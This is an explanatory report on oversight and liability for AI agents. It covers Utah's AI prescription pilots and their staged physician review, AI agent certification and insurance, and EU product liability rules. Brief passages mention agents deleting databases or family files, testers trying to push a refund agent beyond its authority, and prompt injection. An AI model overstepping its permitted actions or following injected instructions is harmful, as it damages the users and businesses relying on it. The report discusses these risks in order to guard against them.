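The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily relax particular rules for one company's product through a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement. The agency that regulates the field must consent, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes earlier agreements covering a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported that Doctronic, Nolla, Legion Health and August AI were running four medical pilots by October 2026.

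Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026. Its agent renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the permitted drugs, which include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The agent may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or alter a treatment plan. Although the agreement's title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

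A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The agent checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to her pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point.

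Nolla's agent writes initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their faces in different lighting, and the agent maps the skin and recommends a treatment, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The agent can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Patients who need anything else are referred to a clinician, as are those whose weekly check-ins show too little improvement.

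| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 5 October 2026 |
| Medicines | About 190 | A short list of topical acne treatments |
| Price | $4 | From $4.99 a month |
| Physician reviews before the prescription is sent | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

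The description of Nolla's stages comes from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, described the second stage slightly differently to KSL, as covering roughly the next 500 patients.

Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ more. The agreement counts the first 250 patients overall, but the company told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. Counting by category is much safer because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy pills could otherwise end advance review for blood thinners.

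### Rules waived and duties imposed

Utah's licensing division agreed not to treat Doctronic's automated renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline clinicians merely because they are named as the prescriber on renewals the agent authorised, provided they did not deal with the patient directly. Once advance review ends, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never looked at the case.

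The agreement also excuses Doctronic's agent from a telehealth provider's duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic separately promises to log every decision point for review. The logs should help the state investigate a mistake, but a patient without the usual right to a record may find it harder to get the evidence herself.

In return, Doctronic must send the state monthly reports on how many renewals the agent accepted and denied and how often physicians agreed. The reports must also include complaints and a random selection of cases. The company must report any harm to a patient that it learns of and list any lawsuits in its final report. Before discussing a renewal, the agent must tell the patient that it is AI and explain how to complain to the state.

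Either the state's AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic breaches its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement becomes void and the licensing division can take action against it as usual. The agreement lists what to measure at each stage but sets no passing score. The state was stricter with Legion Health, whose pilot requires an agreement rate between physicians and the AI of more than 98% at one stage and more than 99% at the next, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

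### Who answers for a wrong prescription

Suppose a patient taking a blood thinner has developed a stomach ulcer but doesn't know it. Doctronic's agent asks about her health, she reports nothing unusual, and it renews the drug. She then has a serious bleed.

The agreement leaves the patient free to pursue any legal remedy, but it does not make Doctronic liable for every bad outcome. She would probably have to show that a careful prescriber would have asked more questions or wanted an examination before renewing the drug. Doctronic must cover any costs the state incurs from the pilot.

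The patient's contract with Doctronic is a further obstacle. According to a JAMA Internal Medicine article summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's terms deny any physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. A malpractice claim usually depends on such a relationship. Michelle Mello of Stanford had raised similar concerns in JAMA Health Forum in March, calling Doctronic's accountability "murky" in a passage quoted by Telecare Aware.

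Doctronic told Fortune that it has a malpractice policy covering the AI. The policy makes the company more likely to be able to pay a large award, which matters for a start-up. But an insurer normally pays only when the company is liable or agrees to settle, so the policy would not help a patient whose claim fails because of the terms of service. Doctronic's obligations in its agreement with the state include having adequate "financial resources" but do not mention insurance.

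Nolla's patients have better protection. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms to disclaim or limit its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, though patients must still prove their claims. Nolla also had to submit those terms to the state before launch. A liability cap like Anthropic's would violate the agreement if it applied to such harm. An arbitration clause might not, because it changes who decides a claim rather than how much the patient can win.

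### What 100 or 500 reviewed patients can show

Suppose physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases. An agent with a true error rate of 3% would get through 100 independent cases without an error about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so a first stage without errors rules out rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a rate of 2%. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so it falls to about 0.6% after 500 cases without an error.

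A single error in the first 100 cases would raise the upper limit on the true error rate to about 4.7%.

These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If physicians notice only 80% of them, finding no errors in the first 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 3.7%. A reviewer who sees only the photographs and answers the agent collected may also miss what the agent missed. For example, if the agent did not ask whether a patient was pregnant, the physician might not notice the omission. Consent fatigue makes such oversights more likely as the reviewer sees more correct recommendations.

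The early patients also have to resemble the later ones. If one patient in 200 has an allergy that the agent handles badly, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it and an 8% chance that none of the first 500 does. Fadul says Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, which could help with rare conditions if the tests included them. He also hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, for whom results from adults would be weaker evidence.

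Nolla's later sampling has a different weakness, which is that it could take weeks to find an error. If errors occur in 1% of cases and a physician checks a random 20 each week, the chance of finding an error that week is only 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). A 95% chance would require checking 299. On average, the physician would find the first error in the sixth week. If the agent wrote 400 prescriptions a week, more than 20 patients would by then have received a wrong one.

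The sample size of 20 is an assumption, but any small sample has the same problem. If Doctronic checks a fixed share of cases, as it plans to, the number of checks will at least grow with use. A 10% sample of 400 prescriptions would have a 33% chance of including an error each week.

Random samples are better at revealing a fault that affects many patients than at protecting any one of them. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 20%, the first week's sample of 20 would almost certainly include an error. Nolla's weekly check-ins may also catch mistakes that the sample misses, since patients will notice a cream that burns, though they are less likely to notice that a blood thinner has become dangerous.

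### Doctronic's results

Doctronic's first published figures cover five months in which physicians reviewed every renewal. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

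Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors, which is accurate only if approval by one of two physicians counts as agreement. The second physician saw only the cases the first had disputed, so the review could correct a first physician who was too cautious but not one who approved too readily. Neither physician approved in the remaining 3% of cases. That rate is acceptable while a doctor can stop the prescription, but it would be worrying for an agent working alone.

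The agent did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and physicians thought it had been overly cautious in 31% of those. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare patients unnecessary doctor's visits. But the earlier results come from the stricter version, and a more permissive one would need a new round of review before those results could be used as evidence for it.

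From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to later data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarises. Some of the other requests may have involved unlisted drugs, unreadable labels or cases that rightly went to a doctor, so the share left uncompleted isn't a failure rate. Still, the service saved much less work than the number of requests suggests.

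In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed requests, the rate would be at least 2.2%. A disagreement does not mean anyone was harmed, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

Doctronic also told Fortune that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. This figure predates the pilot and comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits described in Doctronic's proposal. In that study, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, which did not test the renewal service.

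About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an assessment, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users.

### The doctors' objections and the replies

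On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that the five-member board overseeing the programme was made up of AI specialists and had no doctors.

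The medical objection is that a renewal is often a chance to notice that something has changed. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients he sees after six months often have a different medical history or situation. He also said that the list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the story (2026). The American College of Physicians said that agreement between the AI and reviewing physicians does not by itself show that the system is safe to use independently.

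Missing information is probably the most serious problem. Some drugs on Doctronic's list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. The JAMA Internal Medicine paper found no evidence in the public documents that the agent can see test results or doctors' notes. The agent can ask whether patients have had the tests, but they may misremember. A rule that refers abnormal results to a doctor is useless if the agent never receives the results.

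The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the agent's information with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because doctors also renew prescriptions without seeing the patient or her full record. But a doctor who repeatedly does this carelessly can lose her licence. Under Utah's agreement, the equivalent sanction is for the state to end the pilot.

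Officials replied to the board that they vet each company's safety plan and consult practising specialists, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. Doctronic said it was following the process as designed, with a physician overseeing every prescription in the first phase. The state kept the pilot running but set up a joint working group with the licensing board and removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told KSL that members of the licensing board had helped develop the Nolla pilot.

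### Using staged oversight elsewhere

A homeware shop could introduce its refund agent in the same stages. An employee would approve the first 100 refunds, check the next 400 within a day of payment, and then check a weekly sample. The shop should count each type of refund separately, because an agent that handles cracked kettles well may still mishandle orders that arrive in two parcels.

The number of cases is a poor measure on its own when an agent works quickly. A shop with 200 refunds a day would finish the first stage by lunchtime and all 500 cases on the third day, before the agent had handled a weekend or a sale. The shop should therefore also set a minimum period for each stage. Acne treatment raises a similar problem because a cream may take weeks to work, and a physician could approve a prescription long before anyone knows whether it helped.

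Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is suitable only where someone can still correct the mistake. A shop can usually pay a refund the agent wrongly refused, and a doctor can tell a patient to stop using a wrongly prescribed cream. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, a review the next day is too late, so such actions should still require approval beforehand, however many the agent has got right.

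A fixed list of permitted actions is the easiest feature to copy. Nolla's agent can choose only from its list of topical treatments, and a refund agent could be limited to certain products and amounts. As with the shop's $100 limit, the restriction should be enforced outside the model.

Utah's reporting duties and its ban on liability disclaimers are harder to reproduce elsewhere. The state could demand them because prescribing without a licence is illegal and the companies needed a waiver. A company that sells refund or coding agents needs no such waiver. A large customer could write similar terms into its contract, including monthly error reports and a right to stop using the agent at any time. A small shop would usually have to accept the seller's standard terms.

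## Insurance and certification for AI agents

A small shop that has to accept a seller's standard terms can still look for an agent that an outside body has tested, or for an insurer that will pay for the agent's mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, wants to provide both testing and insurance. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass its audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

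### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC wrote its own standard, AIUC-1, which applies to a particular agent rather than to the model underneath it. AIUC included the July 2026 version with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. That version of the standard has 51 requirements, some of them optional. Among other things, a provider should limit the data its agent can reach, keep logs, tell users they are dealing with AI, and plan for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) that cost customers a lot of money.

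One of AIUC's examples is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The provider has to show that the agent has transaction limits and can use only approved tools, and that the system records each tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The homeware shop would learn much more from this than from a test of the model alone. But AIUC treats human approval of sensitive actions as a supplementary control, so a certified refund agent may have no approval step.

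Auditors accredited by AIUC, such as BSI, check the provider's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. Tests for harmful answers, hallucinations and unauthorised tool calls must take place at least every three months. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the provider decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. A provider could certify an agent that looks up orders and then sell a shop a version that also pays refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools and model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

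### The policy for ElevenLabs' voice agents

ElevenLabs sells agents that talk to customers, such as to handle support calls or book appointments. In February 2026 it announced the first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios modelled on real failures. The policy covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leaks, and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist.

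ElevenLabs' announcement does not name the insurers or give the price, the coverage limit or the exclusions. A policy that pays up to $50 million is very different from one that pays up to $1 million and excludes any model the provider has updated since its last audit. The announcement also came too early to show how the insurers handle claims. A record of the claims they have paid and refused would be more useful to a buyer than the number of tests.

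A customer of ElevenLabs should also ask whom the policy protects. Liability insurance, such as Doctronic's malpractice policy, pays only what the policyholder owes to someone else. If a hotel loses $300,000 because a voice agent quoted the wrong prices, but the hotel's contract caps the provider's liability at $20,000, the provider's insurer would normally pay the hotel no more than $20,000. The hotel would need its own policy to cover the rest.

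ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way" to certification, though customers still have to certify their own agents. It says one customer certified an agent for property enquiries in four weeks. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not prove that a particular customer has configured the agent properly.

Even thousands of tests cannot measure a very low error rate. If one call in 50,000 led to an expensive mistake, an agent would have about an 89% chance of handling 5,835 randomly chosen calls without making one. AIUC's tests are deliberately hard, so they should expose weaknesses sooner than ordinary calls would. But to set a price, an insurer needs to know how often those weaknesses cause losses in normal use, which difficult tests measure poorly.

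### AIUC's interests on both sides

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC earns more if more agents pass. The provider also chooses its auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason not to be too strict.

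AIUC's founders reply that losses on insured agents would reduce the company's commission, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. This gives AIUC a reason to be careful, but perhaps not a strong one. Suppose it would earn $40,000 from certifying an agent and $10,000 a year in commission on the insurance. Refusing the certificate would cost it $50,000 at once. Certifying a weak agent might cost it some commission a year or two later, while the insurers paid the claims. The insurers have much more to lose, so the certificate would be more convincing if they also checked the tests.

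In October 2026 the AICPA, a professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC to offer an assurance certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's security controls. Its involvement partly addresses Zeltser's objection that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority, but AIUC still has an interest in selling insurance.

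Providers continue to seek the certificate. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports that Fieldguide, which sells agents for auditors, obtained it in May and that the financial software company BlackLine obtained it in November.

### What general insurers have begun to exclude

Many businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defamation. These policies traditionally did not mention AI, so an insurer might have had to pay for harm it had not accounted for in its premiums. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, published standard clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Insurers could add these clauses to policies from January 2026.

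| Clause | What it removes | Example at the homeware shop |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation | The agent tells a shopper that a cracked kettle is safe, and it scalds her |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The agent falsely accuses the delivery driver of theft |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work | AI-written instructions for a kettle lead to a fire |

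Verisk's general liability exclusions define generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The model inside an AI agent that handles refunds fits that definition. The harm only has to arise out of generative AI for an exclusion to apply, so a builder who used the technology for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim about the whole job.

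State-level filing records for the AI clauses rose from none in mid-2025 to 4,078 by 31 July 2026, and 2,369 of those were in force, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The figures come from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use these clauses or their own versions by April 2026.

A filing generally lets an insurer use a clause in one state, but it does not show how many customers have the clause in their policies. The filing count therefore does not support the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the clauses, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Two months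 later, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that broad AI exclusions could make policies less attractive because businesses now use AI almost everywhere. Some insurers may prefer to cover the risk and charge more instead. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

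These clauses change little for many of the mistakes agents make, because general liability insurance seldom covers purely financial losses, such as a mistaken refund, and its standard wording does not treat electronic data as property. Even without an AI exclusion, PocketOS would probably have had trouble claiming for its deleted database under such a policy. The clauses matter more in a case like the delivery driver's, because a shop that relied on its general policy for defamation claims could now be uninsured against them.

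Errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a professional service, is more relevant to companies that sell agents. The law firm Fenwick explains that the technology version could cover software failures and that cyber insurance could cover data breaches involving AI. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading to errors and omissions policies too. Those exclusions would leave agent providers with a larger gap in coverage than the changes to general liability insurance.

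A business can also have several policies and still struggle to collect. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes an AIUC report that predicts disputes over which policy should pay. The customer may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the customer gave the agent too much access, so each side's insurer has a reason to wait for the other to pay.

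Specialist policies fill some of the gap. Munich Re and several start-ups sell AI liability cover with limits from $2 million to $50 million, for premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Armilla, one of the start-ups, says it covers incorrect decisions by agents and failures to escalate, among other things, with limits of up to $25 million. Its policy wording mainly concerns claims by third parties. A shop that bought such a policy might therefore not be covered for money its own agent gave away, but the agent's provider could use one to pay the shop's claim.

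Rosanes reported in August that no "admitted" product replaced the excluded cover. Admitted insurers have a state licence, and if one fails, a state guarantee fund usually pays at least part of a claim. A business that buys from a non-admitted insurer may not have this protection, so it should check the insurer's finances as well as the policy wording.

### Why agents are hard to insure

Insurers normally set prices from past losses. A car insurer can estimate the cost of next year's claims from decades of accidents among millions of drivers. AI agents have a short history, and each new model makes some of the earlier evidence less relevant. Some well-known losses are also poor guides. Insurance Business cites the engineering firm Arup, which lost about $25 million in 2024 to criminals who used deepfakes to deceive people. Because that loss came from criminals' use of AI, it is weak evidence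 of how often a company's own agent will make an expensive mistake.

The customers most eager to buy insurance may also be the riskiest. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, found in a survey that interest tended to be higher among firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had a serious incident. If an insurer charges everyone an average price, careful firms may find it too expensive, leaving the insurer with the riskier ones. Certification could help the insurer identify agents with good controls.

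Correlated losses, where one cause harms many customers at once, are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and a year with more than 20 claims would occur less than once in 500 years. The insurer could charge each business $10,000, plus something for its own costs, and be fairly safe.

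Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year of a flaw that affects all of them. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $1 billion, or a century of premiums, in one year out of 100 on average. A limit on each policy reduces the total owed, but the claims still all arrive together. The insurer could spread its business across different models, but a few developers supply most of the leading ones.

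Certification can make failures more correlated across agents. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few certifiers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests miss one kind of error, every agent it has certified may share that weakness, and insurers may have charged too little to cover all of them.

AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Nobody has the loss history to check that figure, and AIUC would benefit if the estimate led more companies to buy insurance. Insurers have reason to be cautious even if they doubt the estimate, because a much smaller failure could exhaust the premiums from a new line of business.

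### What errors cost at 99 cents a task

Suppose a provider uses outcome-based pricing, charging $0.99 for each enquiry its agent resolves, and the agent resolves one million a month. The provider takes in $990,000 a month. If one enquiry in 50,000 causes a $5,000 loss, there are 20 such losses a month, costing $100,000. That is about a tenth of revenue, or 10 cents per enquiry. A provider that had promised to compensate its customers could pay this out of its fees if its other costs were low enough.

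Then the provider releases a faulty update, and for a month, 1% of enquiries each cause a $500 loss. The 10,000 losses are each a tenth as large as before, but together they cost $5 million. The provider would need about five months' revenue to pay for them.

If an update this bad happened once every five years, it would cost an average of about $83,000 a month, slightly less than the ordinary errors. Insurance is still much more useful for the update, because the provider can budget for 20 mistakes a month but may not survive a sudden bill for $5 million. An insurer can manage one provider's bad update if the other providers it covers are unaffected. If the fault came from a model they all use, the insurer could face many $5 million claims in the same month.

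If the provider noticed the fault after one day and withdrew the update, the losses would be about $167,000 instead of $5 million. Testing every three months is far too slow to catch a fault that quickly, and AIUC recommends reassessing an agent after important changes, including a new model version. An insurer might reasonably require gradual releases and daily monitoring before covering updates.

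These are total losses, regardless of who bears them. Under a liability cap like Anthropic's, the provider's customers could bear much of the $5 million. The provider would then look profitable even while its agent lost those customers more money than they paid for it.

### Refunds, performance guarantees and cover for harm

Some sellers of customer-service agents, including Intercom, which developed Fin, have offered performance guarantees. These typically cover how well the agent does its job, such as the share of enquiries it resolves. They give the seller a reason not to exaggerate and let a shop try the product with less risk of wasting its fees.

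A performance guarantee may not cover the harm an agent causes. Suppose a seller promises to refund a shop's fees if its agent resolves fewer than 60% of the shop's enquiries. The agent resolves 700 out of 1,000, and the shop pays $0.99 for each, or $693 in total. One of the 700 was a fraudster's request, and the agent sent him $5,000. Because the agent exceeded its target, the seller owes nothing under the guarantee. If the seller agrees that this enquiry should not count as resolved, it refunds only the $0.99 fee.

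| What went wrong | Refund of the fee | 60% guarantee | Provider's errors and omissions insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent resolves only 40% of enquiries | Nothing, because the shop pays only for resolved ones | Returns the fees | Normally nothing |
| It wrongly refuses a refund and the shopper gives up | $0.99, if anyone notices | Nothing, if the seller counts the case as resolved | Nothing unless someone makes a claim |
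| It pays a fraudster $5,000 | $0.99 | Nothing, if the agent met its target | May pay if the provider is liable and no exclusion applies |
| An update causes 10,000 losses of $500 | $9,900 in total | Nothing, if the agent met its target | May pay up to the policy limit, on the same conditions |

The guarantee can reward the wrong behaviour. An agent that approved every refund would resolve many enquiries, please most shoppers and easily meet its target, but the shop would lose money on false claims. A shop could reduce this problem by counting an enquiry as resolved only if the outcome followed its returns policy, and by checking a random sample each week.

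Compensating customers in full for harm would cost a provider more than a performance guarantee. In the example above, the provider would need about 10 cents per enquiry for ordinary errors and another 8 cents for the occasional bad update, so it would have to charge about $1.17 instead of $0.99, before any insurer's costs and profit. A seller that offers full protection at no extra charge may have an unusually reliable agent, but a buyer should first check what the promise excludes and whether the seller could pay if all its customers claimed in the same month.

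## European Union rules on product liability and AI

European Union law makes a seller pay for some kinds of harm even if its guarantee or contracts exclude them. The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective products, even if it was careful.

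The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old rules applied only to products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

An agent launched earlier stays under the old rules until someone substantially modifies it. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Giving a refund agent the power to close shoppers' accounts would probably be a substantial modification, while giving it a slightly better model for the same job probably would not. Because providers update their agents so often, the parties to a claim may first have to argue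 about which law applies.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The explanatory recitals in the adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treat a company that develops AI systems as a manufacturer, whether the software runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. This largely settles, for the EU, whether an AI system is a product or a service, which Anthropic described to its investors as an open question. But the directive does not count information as a product, so a chatbot's false answer about refunds may fall outside the rules. That exclusion may not apply to a deletion, because it is an action the software takes.

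A company that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the maker is also liable as a manufacturer. If the homeware shop rents its refund agent and calls it the shop's own assistant, the shop may be liable as the software's manufacturer even though it wrote none of the code.

The model developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. An injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can then try to recover some of it from the other. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the agent provider's instructions. This defence could matter a lot if a harness passed on a dangerous command it should have blocked.

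Many leading AI developers are American, and when a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's appointed EU representative. If there is neither, the person can claim from a company that handles warehousing, packing or dispatch, but this rarely applies to software. Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, which contracts with European consumers, might count as an importer. If a small foreign provider sells directly from its website, the injured person may have nobody in Europe to sue.

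The rules exempt free software supplied outside any business. A company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for defects in that software.

### Defects in software that learns and changes

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect or that the law requires. The test is about safety, not performance, so an agent that buys an aluminium kettle for an induction hob has failed at its task but is not defective in this sense.

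Courts must take into account a product's ability to learn after its release. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The argument that nobody instructed an AI agent to take a harmful action is therefore a weak defence. Manufacturers also cannot avoid liability for a dangerous product by adding warnings, so a clause telling users to check every action would not be enough.

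Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration. A claimant could argue that consent fatigue is just as foreseeable. But a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, and clicking past a clear warning about a deletion might be enough.

For most goods, the manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. A software maker cannot use this defence while it controls the product, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. It is liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety, although the Directive creates no separate duty to issue updates. A provider that runs its agent in the cloud will rarely be able to argue that the agent had left its control.

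A manufacturer's control does not always extend to other companies' tools that customers connect to its product. The manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. If a shop adds an unknown plug-in that wipes its shoppers' phones, the agent provider can argue that the plug-in was never part of its product. That argument would be weaker if the provider had presented the plug-in as one of the agent's features.

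The rules are fairly strict about prompt injection. If an attacker exploits a weakness that makes a product defective, the attacker's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. It is uncertain whether every agent that follows injected instructions is defective, since developers admit that no model resists all such attacks. A manufacturer may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. That defence is unlikely to apply to prompt injection, because the weakness is well known, even though nobody has managed to remove it.

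### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the case. If a family's AI agent deletes the family's files, the family is unlikely to be able to do this without the provider's logs. Once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The provider can also ask for the family's evidence.

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. The recitals also mention legal privilege, which kept Workday's bias tests private in the American case against the company. The law firm Reed Smith's briefing *EU Product Liability Directive* warns that many EU countries do not extend privilege to in-house lawyers. A seller that runs its safety tests through its own legal department may therefore have to hand over the results.

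Several presumptions make the claimant's job easier:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
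| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The last of these presumptions will probably matter most for AI. A claimant does not have to explain how the system works, or why that makes the case hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of the presumptions, so a provider with good logs could still show that the user had asked for the deletion.

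A manufacturer cannot limit or exclude this liability to the injured person by contract, and national law cannot cap it. Anthropic's consumer cap would therefore not reduce a valid claim of this kind. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. A provider that pays a family €50,000 might recover only part of it from the model developer if the contract between them caps the developer's liability.

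### A family's photographs and a company's accounts

Suppose a couple run a bakery through a small company and keep its files on the same cloud drive as their family photographs. They ask a personal agent to remove duplicates. A faulty update makes the agent treat any folder unopened for a year as a duplicate, and it deletes the photographs and the bakery's old accounts. A specialist charges €800 to recover the photographs. Rebuilding the accounts costs €6,000, and the bakery loses €15,000 in profit because the accounts are not ready in time to support a loan application.

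| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €800 to recover the photographs | Yes | The data were private, and the cost of restoring them counts |
| Photographs that come back free from a backup | Usually not | The family has lost no money |
| Distress at photographs lost for good | It depends on the country | National law decides on non-material losses |
| Photographs the couple also use on the bakery's website | No | Any professional use excludes data |
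| €6,000 to rebuild the accounts | No | The data were professional and the loss is a company's |
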